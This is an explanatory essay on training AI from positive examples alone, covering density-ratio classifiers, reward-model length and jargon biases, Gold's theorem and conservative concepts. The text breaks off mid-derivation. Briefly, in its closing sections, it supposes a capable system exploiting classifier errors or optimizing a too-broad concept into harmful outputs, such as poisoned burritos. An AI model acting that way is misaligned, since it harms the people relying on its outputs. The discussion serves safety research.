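# Training AI on Positive Examples Alone, and the Unintended Preferences It Learns

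## Objectives that learn only from good examples

A positive-only objective is a training objective that uses no examples labeled "bad". The learner receives examples of what somebody wants more of and must infer what else qualifies. Engineers train fault detectors this way on recordings of machines running normally, advertisers train on clicks, and AI companies train language models on examples of good answers. The approach is attractive mostly because good examples are often already available, while bad ones are rare, expensive to collect or unrecorded. However, people approve an example as a whole because of only some of its features, and the data do not show which ones.

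Take a company that wants better customer service. It collects 200 answers that its supervisors approved. Nearly all of them are long and formal, and one team wrote them. Each answer is an exemplar, an example supplied as an instance of what the company wants, and the 200 together are the exemplar set. The size is realistic. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends starting with 50 well-crafted examples, and Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* suggests 100. (OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.)

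*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) also shows one group's habits spreading through a machine in customer service. It studied 5,172 support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, and the low-skill agents began to write more like the high-skill ones. However, the paper describes models that learn from tasks done well and tasks done poorly, whereas the company with the 200 answers has only good examples.

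### Four uses for the same 200 answers

The company could mix its exemplars with ten thousand old replies that nobody has reviewed, and train a classifier to find more like the approved ones. This is called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) points out that an example can lack a label because it is bad or because nobody has labeled it yet. Most PU methods therefore make an assumption about which positives get labeled, usually that every true positive had the same chance of being labeled ("selected completely at random", or SCAR).

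Or it could ignore the old replies and build a one-class model, which learns what the 200 look like and flags whatever does not fit.

Another possible method is to score each new answer by its similarity to the good examples. This requires an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model. Texts that the model treats as alike have embeddings that are close together. Some of the quality filters that select training text for language models use related methods.

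Finally, the company could train a system to write its own answers in imitation of the 200. Such a system is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions or, here, a customer's question to an answer. The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts a language model to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answers more probable. A less direct method, adversarial imitation, trains a classifier to distinguish the examples from the policy's outputs and rewards the policy when the classifier mistakes its outputs for examples.

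Compare what the company could do with 200 rejected answers as well. If some of those were long, formal and wrong, a classifier would have direct evidence that length and formality are not enough. Preference pairs supply another kind of evidence: a person sees two answers to one question and picks the better. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, whose score then serves as the reward when they train another model or select among its outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form, the Bradley-Terry model, for the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

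$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and only the difference between the two scores matters. If both answers are long and length adds the same amount to each score, that amount cancels, and the model learns nothing about length from the pair. Imitation has no such cancellation. According to Lambert, instruction tuning gives the model a specific response to learn, while preference training also shows it which responses to avoid.

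Training on pairs of good and bad answers can also teach unintended preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, only slightly more than half. Yet on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, reward models trained on that dataset disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Bad examples help only when they differ from the good ones in informative ways, and a positive-only objective provides no such contrast.

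### What the best classifier computes

Let $x$ be an item, here an answer together with its question. The exemplar distribution $p(x)$ is the probability that the process that filled the exemplar set would produce $x$. The contrast distribution $q(x)$ is the same probability for the contrast set, the data an objective compares the exemplars against. The intended concept $C$ is the set of items the company wants, for example answers that are true and civil and that solve the customer's problem. Features are properties of $x$, such as its length, tone or author, or whether it quotes the refund rule correctly. A feature is incidental if membership in $C$ does not depend on it.

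$p$ describes only the part of $C$ that somebody wrote down, approved and put in the folder, in the proportions in which it appears there.

Now train a classifier $D$ on equal numbers of items from $p$ and $q$, and have it output the probability that an item came from $p$. With the usual logarithmic scoring, training maximizes

$$V(D) = \int \big[\, p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

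A classifier with no limits on its flexibility can choose its output separately at every $x$, so it is enough to maximize the bracket at one point. Write $a = p(x)$, $b = q(x)$ and $y = D(x)$. The derivative of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero exactly when $y = a/(a+b)$. The function is concave, so this is its maximum, and the best classifier is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = \frac{\rho(x)}{1+\rho(x)}, \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

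Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) for a classifier that separates real data from a generator's output, but the proof holds wherever the two samples come from. The density ratio $\rho$ is how many times as probable an item is among the exemplars as in the contrast set. The formula for the classifier's output, $\rho/(1+\rho)$, does not include the intended concept $C$. The output increases with $\rho$, so ranking items by it is the same as ranking them by density ratio.

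The result holds fairly generally. Unequal sample sizes only multiply the estimated ratio by a constant, as *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) notes, so they don't change the order. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) derives the matching formula for squared error and lists other common losses for which the best output still increases with the ratio. Real classifiers only approximate this best output because they have finite data and limited flexibility.

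In the customer-service case, suppose 90% of the exemplars are long and 95% are correct, compared with 30% and 80% of the old replies. Suppose too that length and correctness are independent within each set, so their ratios multiply.

| Answer | Density ratio $p/q$ | Best classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 3.56 | 0.78 |
| Long, wrong | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Short, correct | 0.17 | 0.15 |
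| Short, wrong | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The classifier ranks a long wrong answer well above a short correct one. This ranking is the optimum of the training objective, not the result of a training error. If we keep the same 200 exemplars and change only the contrast set, so that 90% of its answers are also long, length no longer affects the ratio. Correct answers then get a ratio of 1.19 and wrong ones 0.25, which reverses the order of the two middle rows.

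Objectives without an explicit contrast set often have an implied one. Ranking items by $p(x)$ alone, as some one-class models do, gives the same order as ranking by $p/q$ with $q$ constant, as if every possible text were equally common in the contrast set. For imitation the relevant quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

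which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over items from $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and swapping them generally changes its value. Put the policy $\pi$ in the place of $q$: the average SFT loss per answer equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over questions, plus a constant that training cannot change. So a perfect imitator reproduces all of $p$, and that includes the length, the formality and the team's turns of phrase.

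### A test for an unintended preference

An unintended preference is a tendency to score something higher, or produce it more often, because of a feature the designers did not mean to reward. Testers can detect one by changing a single incidental feature, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the score or output changes. For example, they can cut a 300-word answer to 120 words without losing a fact and score both versions. To test a policy, the company can change the exemplars, training one copy on the original 200 exemplars and another on shortened versions, then asking both the same questions.

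*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) states the strict standard, which a reward model meets when $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$ of an incidental feature. Here $T(z)$ is the question and answer as they would have been with the feature set to $z$. Hardly any trained model will meet this standard exactly, so researchers usually report an average change in score, or how often a preference flips. *DynaCF* (2026), for instance, neutralizes the formatting, verbosity or tone of the preferred answer in a pair and checks whether the reward model now scores it below the rejected one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) requires the score to rise when a rewrite adds the behavior to the weaker answer and to fall when a rewrite removes it from the stronger one.

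It is hard to hold everything else fixed in such a test. Simply comparing the average score of long answers with that of short ones also picks up the effects of everything else that goes with length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the initial vowel affected a reward model's scores. They could be fairly sure the true effect was about zero, but the comparison of averages found a penalty, which grew as they added more typos. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite each review with a different opening did not solve the problem, because it also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6.

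The remedy is to compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, so that both texts have been rewritten. This comparison gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added. The proof that it works assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the change, and that they add to the reward without interacting with the feature being tested.

Length effects in leading reward models were much smaller when measured with the double rewrite than with the comparison of averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of measurement. But the effect does not seem to vanish. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite and still found that preference models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, where indifference would give about 50%.

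The test detects that a score depends on a feature, but people have to judge whether anyone intended that. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Preference models picked the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For vagueness, the disagreement was over 50%, which is much harder to excuse.

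### Where such preferences come from

Sometimes the cause is a feature that all the examples share. If every one of the 200 answers closes with the team's sign-off, the company has no example of a good answer without it. A one-class model may flag an answer that leaves it out, and an imitator will write it every time. Google Cloud warns customers that if every training example has a "question:" and a "context:" field and live prompts omit the context, the tuned model will not recognize the pattern, even for a question it saw in training. A contrast set does not necessarily help. Where neither sample contains any short, informal answers, $p$ and $q$ are both zero and the ratio is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the best classifier need not be defined there. A real classifier still outputs a number there, which depends on how the learner extrapolates.

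An unintended preference can also arise when a feature is more common in the exemplars than in the contrast set. Length, in the table above, is a simple example. The classifier marked short answers down even though some exemplars were short, so a difference in frequency is enough. Imitation has a similar problem when the exemplars don't match the situations the system will meet in use. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a dataset in which 60% of the responses say "I cannot answer this" when only 5% should, and warns that the model will likely refuse too often. Every refusal in that dataset could still be correct for its question.

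The remaining cause is that the formula or the representation itself favors some feature, largely regardless of the exemplars. The probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, none of them above one, so it tends to shrink as the text gets longer. A one-class model that scores by total probability therefore tends to favor short answers, even if its exemplars are long. SFT can have the opposite bias. When the training loss weights every token equally, a 400-token answer contributes eight times as many terms as a 50-token one, so the long exemplars influence the model most. And if an embedding places texts by tone more than by factual content, similarity to the exemplars will mostly measure tone, and a courteous wrong answer will be very close to a courteous right one.

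Each cause needs a different fix. If all the company's exemplars share a feature, it can add good answers that lack that feature. If the comparison is lopsided, it can change the contrast set, and if the formula is slanted, it can replace the formula. These causes can also push the same feature in opposite directions. For example, a one-class model might learn from the 200 answers that long answers are normal, while its scoring rule marks them down. A test on length would then show little effect until someone changed either the example answers or the scoring rule.

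## Why good examples alone do not fix the boundary of a concept

The company's 200 answers fit "good customer service" and "one team's writing" equally well. Since the 1960s, theorists have studied what a learner can infer from good examples alone if it knows which concepts are possible and has unlimited computing power. For most collections of possible concepts, it cannot find the boundary of the right one, although it can often achieve a weaker but still useful result.

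### A guess that is too broad never meets a counterexample

Suppose the company's learner can already recognize a correct answer and only has to find out the house rule on bullet points. The rule may allow at most $n$ of them, for some number $n$, or it may set no limit. Let $L_n$ be the set of correct answers with at most $n$ bullet points, and $L_\infty$ the set of all correct answers. The sets are nested:

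$$L_0 \subset L_1 \subset L_2 \subset \cdots \subset L_\infty$$

The learner sees approved answers one at a time and, after each, guesses which set they come from. The answers may come in any order, with repeats, but every member of the true set must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right set and never changes its guess after that. E. Mark Gold introduced this criterion, called identification in the limit, in a 1967 paper on learning languages from example sentences. He proved that no learner can meet it for every set in a collection that contains both an endless chain of sets, each containing the previous one and at least one new member, and the union of that chain.

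Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, presents the proof as a procedure for making any given learner fail. The examples come from $L_0$ until the learner settles on $L_0$, then include answers with one bullet point until it settles on $L_1$, and so on. The earlier examples remain valid at every stage because each set contains the one before it. If the learner keeps switching forever, it changes its guess infinitely often and so never identifies $L_\infty$, the set that all the examples together make up. If it fails to switch at some stage, say to $L_5$, all further examples come from $L_5$. The true set is then $L_5$, and the learner never settles on it.

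For positive-only objectives, the most important case is a learner that jumps to $L_\infty$ too early. A good example can show that a guess is too narrow by falling outside it, but no good example can show that a guess is too broad, because every member of the true set is also a member of the larger one. Only a bad example could refute the broad guess, such as a correct answer that a supervisor rejected for having six bullet points.

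The natural way to avoid guessing too large a set is to guess the smallest one that fits the examples so far. This works if every possible rule limits the number of bullet points. If the rule is "at most five", an answer with five bullet points eventually appears, and the learner is right from then on. But if "no limit" ($L_\infty$) is also possible and is the true rule, the learner keeps raising its guessed limit forever and is never right.

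Gold's theorem applies to every learner, whatever its built-in preferences. Johnson corrects several writers who thought a learner could get around it by preferring simple hypotheses or by noticing which sentences never appear. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap, not from the complexity of any one language. Even an infinite collection of languages is trivially learnable if no two share a sentence, because one example identifies the right language.

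In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that a collection is identifiable if and only if every set $L$ in it has a "tell-tale", a finite group of members of $L$ that no smaller candidate inside $L$ fully contains. Once the learner has seen those examples, it can name $L$, because the true set cannot be a narrower one. A single answer with five bullet points is a tell-tale for $L_5$. But $L_\infty$ has none, since any finite batch of answers has some highest number of bullet points $m$, and $L_m$ contains the whole batch. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025), very few collections meet Angluin's condition, and researchers have largely read the theorem as an impossibility result.

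### Accepting only what every hypothesis accepts

Gold's learner has unlimited time but must be exactly right. The statistical version of the problem allows some error but fixes the number of examples. The examples are drawn at random from the good items, and the error is the share of all items, good and bad, that the learner misclassifies in use. For a given class of hypotheses $\mathcal{H}$ (the concepts that might be the right one), there must be a sample size after which the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever hypothesis is true and however the items are distributed.

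One strategy is to accept an item only if every hypothesis that fits the sample $S$ accepts it. The resulting set is the closure of the sample:

$$\mathrm{clos}(S) = \bigcap_{h \in \mathcal{H},\; S \subseteq h} h$$

The true concept is one of the sets in this intersection, so the closure contains no bad items. Its only errors are the good items it excludes, which makes it the natural starting point for the conservative concepts in the next section.

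The strategy works well for rectangles. Plot every answer by its length and its reading level, and suppose the good ones are exactly those inside some rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The closure is then the smallest such rectangle around the exemplars, and it can miss only strips along the four sides of the true one. If a strip holds a fraction $\varepsilon/4$ of the good answers, $n$ random draws all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon/4)^n$. Adding up the four sides, the chance of leaving out more than $\varepsilon$ of the good answers is at most

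$$4(1-\varepsilon/4)^n \le 4e^{-\varepsilon n/4}$$

With 200 random exemplars, the company could be 95% confident that it was leaving out no more than about 9% of good answers.

Suppose instead that the good answers are those on one side of a straight line, the kind of boundary a linear classifier draws. For example, a weighted sum of length and reading level might have to pass a threshold. The closure is then the intersection of all half-planes that contain the exemplars, which is the smallest convex polygon around them. If the good answers lie on a circle, that polygon touches the circle only at the exemplars, so the learner rejects every good answer it has not seen.

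No learner can reliably find a straight-line boundary from a modest number of good examples alone. Suppose there are very many points on a circle. In one situation, all of them are good and equally common. In another, a single point $x$ is bad and makes up half of the cases the system will encounter in use, while the remaining points are good and equally common. Both are possible because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. A modest sample of good points looks the same in either situation, since it almost certainly doesn't include $x$. But the learner has to accept nearly all the unseen points in the first situation, and in the second it has to reject $x$, which could be any of them. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides avoid this problem because they can exclude a single point only if it is the highest, lowest, leftmost or rightmost.

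Whether a class of concepts can be learned depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can split in every possible way. When a learner sees both good and bad examples, a class is learnable exactly when this number is finite. With good examples alone, the VC dimension of the class's finite intersections has to be finite, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, recount from earlier work. Rectangles meet this condition because they intersect in rectangles, which have VC dimension 4. Half-planes have VC dimension 3 but intersect in polygons, which can pick out any subset of the points on a circle, so the dimension of the intersections is infinite. Half-planes therefore can't be learned from good examples alone, even though a straight line is about the simplest boundary there is. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis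 (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable when the learner also has unlabeled samples from a suitable reference distribution.

### When the answer must belong to the class

The closure of a sample need not be one of the hypotheses. When the hypotheses are half-planes, for example, the closure can be a polygon, which software that stores only straight-line rules cannot use. A proper learner must output a member of $\mathcal{H}$. In ordinary learning, this requirement does not change which classes are learnable. Its effect on learning from positive examples alone was unknown until Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class is properly learnable in that setting if and only if it has finite VC dimension and a property they call uniform exterior separability.

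The property concerns the items outside the closure, which the exemplars do not force the learner to accept. It requires that for every tolerance $\eta$ there is a number $M$ such that, whatever the sample, some list of $M$ hypotheses from the class all fit the sample, and each item outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction $\eta$ of them. A learner that picks from the list at random will then accept any particular bad item with probability at most $\eta$. Half-planes do not have this property. Each one covers about half of any large enough circle, so some point far from the sample lies in about half the list or more.

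A small example on the whole numbers shows how randomness helps. Suppose the class consists of $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, and every set $\{1, 2, i\}$ with $i$ at least 3, and the sample contains many 1s and 2s and no other numbers. The closure is $\{1, 2\}$, which is not in the class. The learner can instead output $\{1, 2, i\}$ with $i$ chosen at random from $N$ numbers. The choice of $i$ is probably wrong, but each wrong number is included with probability at most $1/N$, so the expected share of false acceptances is at most $1/N$. This refutes Natarajan's 1987 conjecture that a class is properly learnable only if it contains the closure of every sample.

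In this example the learner can take its randomness from the sample itself, by using the count of 1s as $i$. Ben-David and colleagues also found classes that a randomized proper learner can learn but no deterministic one can. When a learner has both good and bad examples, any rule that picks a hypothesis fitting them succeeds on a learnable class. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this isn't true with good examples alone, because some deterministic proper learner can learn certain classes on which every deterministic rule that picks a fitting hypothesis fails. A perfect fit to good examples alone is therefore weaker evidence that the learner has learned the concept than a perfect fit to both kinds.

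### Why shared features look like part of the concept

A learner can also weigh the hypotheses that fit the examples instead of intersecting them. In psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's number game, a program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 by a hidden rule, and the player judges which other numbers it would produce. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, most people expect 32 but not 12, although "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit the examples.

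The standard explanation is the size principle. If the program draws its examples at random from the set $h$, each particular number has probability $1/|h|$, where $|h|$ is the number of members. For $n$ independent examples $X$,

$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^n & \text{if every example is in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this likelihood by the hypothesis's prior probability. The range contains 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers. If these are the only two rules the learner considers and they start out equally probable, each example multiplies the odds in favor of powers of two by 50/7.

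| Examples | Odds for "powers of two" | Probability that 12 belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 12% |
| 2, 16 | 51 to 1 | 2% |
| 2, 16, 4 | 364 to 1 | 0.3% |

The same arithmetic applies to an incidental feature. Suppose the team that wrote the 200 exemplars writes half of all good answers at the company, in a recognizable style. The narrower reading, "good answers in this style", then covers half as many answers as "good answers", so each exemplar doubles the odds in its favor, and $n$ exemplars multiply them by $2^n$. That is a factor of 1,024 after 10 exemplars and about $10^{60}$ after 200, which outweighs any reasonable prior in favor of the broader reading. But a single exemplar in another style reduces the likelihood of the narrower reading to zero, so a few varied examples can be more useful than many similar ones.

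This reasoning holds only if the exemplars are random draws from the concept. If the supervisors reviewed only one team's work, all 200 exemplars would have that team's style under either reading, and the factor of $2^n$ disappears. Applying the factor anyway would mistake a fact about who was sampled for a fact about what people want. Supervised fine-tuning similarly favors the narrower reading. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a set $h$ has a loss of $\log|h|$ per exemplar, so halving the set while still covering every exemplar lowers the loss by $\log 2$ per exemplar, whether or not the sampling was fair.

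People's judgments of similarity also fit the size principle, at least roughly. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) estimated how much weight each shared feature carries when people judge how alike two things are. The principle predicts that features fewer objects have should weigh more. The average correlation between a feature's weight and the number of objects with it was −0.43 across 15 categories of words and −0.63 across 17 other word datasets. The strength of the effect varied considerably between similar datasets, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why. They also describe a derivation by Navarro and Perfors that does not assume random sampling. It shows that a preference for small sets follows from the assumption that learners look for features that make the objects that have them resemble one another.

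### A test on five language models

Language models do not reliably make the same inference from examples in a prompt. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all released in 2024 or earlier. They used the number game, with 146 sets of one to four numbers and 33 candidate rules, and a similar game with 500 cities. They checked whether a model's yes-or-no answers agreed best with the smallest rule that fit the examples, and whether that agreement grew with more examples, as it does for people.

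When the prompt contained only the task and the examples, the models usually did no better than chance. Llama answered "yes" to 85% of the number questions, while people did so for 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a test of which numbers have which properties, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the failure.

Padmanabhan and colleagues then listed the relevant properties of every number in the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. Most models now showed a growing preference for the smallest rule, and GPT-4o closely matched people on the number game. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, with two worked examples, had a similar effect. Results for the other models were less consistent, and Gemma showed no clear pattern.

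These experiments changed only the prompts, not the models' weights. They show that a model can have the candidate rules available without using them to interpret examples. They don't show what the same model would learn from fine-tuning on those examples, where the loss directly rewards narrowing. The number game is also unusually simple because 33 candidate rules cover it, while nobody can write out such a list for what might make a customer-service answer good.

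### Producing good items is easier than spotting bad ones

A system that writes answers does not have to identify the concept. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed Gold's game so that the learner only has to produce new members of the true set and eventually stop making mistakes. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages (one whose languages can be numbered one, two, three and so on). In the bullet-point example, a system that writes only correct answers without bullet points is right under every rule in the chain, so it never needs to learn which rule is true.

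But such a system covers very little if the rule turns out to be "no limit". *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) studies how much breadth a generator must give up to stay valid. If the members of the language are ranked in a fixed order, one generator can always cover half of them in the long run. This is the best possible guarantee, because an adversary can reveal the other half first. Even a generator that does well overall may miss whole regions of an embedding, such as certain topics or styles, and for some collections of languages no valid generator can avoid this. When the embedding has two or more dimensions, there may also be no single best generator, so a designer has to decide which possible targets to favor, since the examples don't determine this.

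Finding a model's errors is much harder than producing valid items. Karbasi and colleagues considered a detector that sees a sequence of true statements and can check, for any statement, whether the model can produce it. The detector must eventually decide correctly whether the model ever produces a false statement. They proved that this is possible for a collection of languages exactly when the collection is identifiable in Gold's sense, which very few collections are.

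One half of the proof is straightforward. A learner that has identified the true language can search the model's outputs for one that lies outside it. The other half shows that a learner with a working detector can identify the language. The learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's set of outputs. If a candidate lacks some true statement, the learner rules it out when that statement appears among the examples. If a candidate contains everything true plus something false, no example rules it out, but the detector eventually reports an error in it. The learner names the first candidate on its list that passes both checks, and eventually that candidate is the true language. Detection therefore cannot be easier than identification.

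In the bullet-point case, a model might write a correct answer with seven bullet points when no approved answer so far has had more than five. The answer may break the rule, or the rule may allow seven bullet points and no approved answer has used that many yet. A detector given only approved answers cannot eventually settle such cases for every possible rule.

Labeled bad examples remove the obstacle for every countable collection. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement, each marked true or false, it can report an error once a statement marked false appears among the model's outputs, and otherwise report none. Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is fairly loose, because the theorem requires every false statement to appear eventually and a real set of human judgments is finite.

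### Correct is not the same as wanted

Automatic checkers also supply negative evidence. A proof checker, for example, can reject every invalid proof, and a company might have software that reliably catches any misstatement of its refund rules. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study how much a perfect checker can help a system meant to produce valuable mathematics. Their model has a set $F$ of formally valid statements, which the checker recognizes, and an unknown subset $H$ of valuable ones. The system receives examples from $H$, which represent the published literature. Its outputs can be false, valuable, or valid but worthless. The paper's example of a valid but worthless output is an identity that combines the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

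Li and colleagues proved that the checker does not change which collections allow a generator to cover all the unseen valuable statements and nothing else. If two candidates for $H$ lie inside the same $F$, the checker gives the same verdicts whichever is true, so it does not help determine which one people want. It rejects only statements outside $F$, whereas labeled bad examples could also include statements that are valid but worthless.

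With the checker, a generator can output everything that passes, and so cover every valuable statement without asserting a false one, but it will also output endless trivia. Li and colleagues calculated this tradeoff exactly for one family of languages. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the valuable statements that the literature records. A generator that produces only finitely many worthless statements can guarantee coverage of at most $\alpha/2$ of the valuable ones. If it may produce infinitely many, even as a vanishing share of its output, the limit rises to $1-\alpha/2$. When the literature records half of the valuable statements, these limits are 25% and 75%.

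A checker for the company's refund rules would stop false answers, but it would not show whether customers need the long, formal style of the examples. Nor would it settle any other choice between correct answers that the examples leave open.

### How far the theorems reach

Gold's learner has to be exactly right for every possible order of examples, with no deadline. Johnson argues that these conditions leave the theorem with little significance for child language, since children encounter fairly normal sentences and need only end up close to the language around them. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is no obstacle to making calculators. A mistake about an eighth bullet point would likewise matter very little to the company if hardly any answer would ever need more than seven.

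The statistical results allow for small errors but place no limits on the distribution of items. The circle argument relied on a bad item that makes up half of all traffic and looks no different from the good ones. Ordinary customers' questions may never produce such a case. But I would not count on that for a system trained against a classifier's score, because the training pushes the system toward whatever the classifier wrongly accepts.

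Karbasi and colleagues make simplifying assumptions that mostly help the detector. In their model, every statement is clearly true or false, the training data contain no mistakes, and computation is unlimited. Detection from correct examples alone should be no easier without these assumptions. Karbasi and colleagues also expect the result to hold when the examples arrive at random rather than in an order chosen by an adversary.

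The positive theorem about generation has a real weakness, which is that it gives no bound on how many examples a generator needs. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked how many are enough for the generator to be sure of a valid new output. If several candidate languages share only a finite set of strings and the examples so far are exactly that set, any new string is wrong for at least one candidate. For context-free languages, a standard class defined by grammars with simple rewriting rules, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples, even with only two candidates. For the simpler regular languages, the number can grow doubly exponentially with the number of candidates.

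The most generous assumption is that the examples come from the whole concept. Gold's game eventually presents every member of the concept, and the guarantee for rectangles requires random draws from all the good answers. The company's folder meets neither condition, because one team wrote everything in it. The smallest rectangle around that team's answers may leave out most of the good answers that other people would write, and adding 2,000 more from the same team would barely move its sides.

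## Keeping a system close to its examples for safety

Some AI safety researchers want a system to learn a concept that is too narrow. When the company's learner rejects good answers, the company only loses those answers. But if a far more capable system learns too broad a concept and then searches for whatever fits it best, it may settle on something harmful that nobody thought to exclude. In the mid-2010s, several researchers discussed keeping a system close to good examples as a safeguard. Their usual test case was a machine that can arrange atoms freely and has to make a burrito that is safe to eat.

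### A burrito without a list of poisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called the goal a conservative concept. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains it by starting with an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and $9^{999}$. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. A list of just the four positive examples includes the fewest, but it is not a simple rule and leaves nothing new to produce.

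A conservative concept is a simple rule that admits as little as possible beyond the examples. The rule must be simple because otherwise any set of numbers could be a hypothesis, and the closure of the sample would be the sample itself.

In the burrito case, the system is given five burritos and five other objects. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule need not exclude poison unless one of the bad examples was poisoned. If the designer adds a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the bad examples, the rule may still allow ricin, and after a burrito with ricin is added, it may still allow radioactive iodine. A narrow rule around the good burritos should exclude all three, because no good burrito contained any of them. The designer would then only have to supply burritos that happen to be safe, without thinking of every poison.

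Adding more bad examples does not obviously help. *Communicating concepts in value learning* argues that even millions of examples of acceptable and unacceptable burritos would probably not teach the concept to a system with superhuman engineering ability, because they cannot cover most of what it could build. Taylor et al. (2016) make a similar point about screwdrivers. A classifier needs bad examples like the ones it will encounter in use, but a system that builds whatever the classifier scores highest will run into odd edge cases that the training data barely covered.

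Yudkowsky wanted the rule to apply to the burritos themselves, not to images of them, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. He also extended the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy and cook ingredients rather than build nanomachines, and it could flag an unusual step for a person to check.

There is also a formal argument for keeping a classifier narrow when people adapt to it. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) discusses a school that publishes a cutoff score for admission. If the cutoff is slightly too high, qualified students just below it can study more and reach it, which corrects some of the wrong rejections. If it is too low, unqualified students can improve just enough to reach it while remaining unqualified, which adds to the wrong acceptances.

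However, Sharma and Sun don't count it as an error when a qualified candidate has to make an effort to be accepted. Support agents at the company might pad good short answers to satisfy the classifier, and this would not count as an error either.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* gives a formal version. The system learns a distribution $b$ over possible burritos from files that specify the exact arrangement of atoms in some training burritos. Taylor imagines it using a variant of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. If $b$ matches the distribution of training burritos, sampling from it should be about as safe as making another burrito in the usual way.

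But the machine may be unable to print most of what $b$ describes. Let $f$ be the feasible set, the burritos it can print. The machine could sample from $b|f$, which is $b$ restricted to $f$ with the relative probabilities unchanged, but this can be dangerous. Solomonoff induction never gives any possibility a probability of exactly zero, so if the only printable burritos contain hostile nanomachines, $b|f$ will produce one every time.

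Taylor's warning signal is the number of bits of unnaturalness,

$$k = -\log_2 P_b(B \in f)$$

where $B$ is a random burrito drawn from $b$. If half of $b$'s burritos are printable, $k$ is 1. If one in a million is, $k$ is about 20. The measure also works for any other distribution $g$ from which the system might sample:

$$k = \log_2 \max_x \frac{g(x)}{b(x)}$$

The two formulas agree when $g$ is $b|f$, because restricting $b$ to $f$ divides the probability of every burrito in $f$ by the same number, $P_b(B \in f)$.

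Now let $c(x)$ be the cost of burrito $x$, which must never be negative. By the definition of $k$, no burrito is more than $2^k$ times as probable under $g$ as under $b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_g[c] = \sum_x g(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x 2^k\, b(x)\,c(x) = 2^k\,\mathbb{E}_b[c]$$

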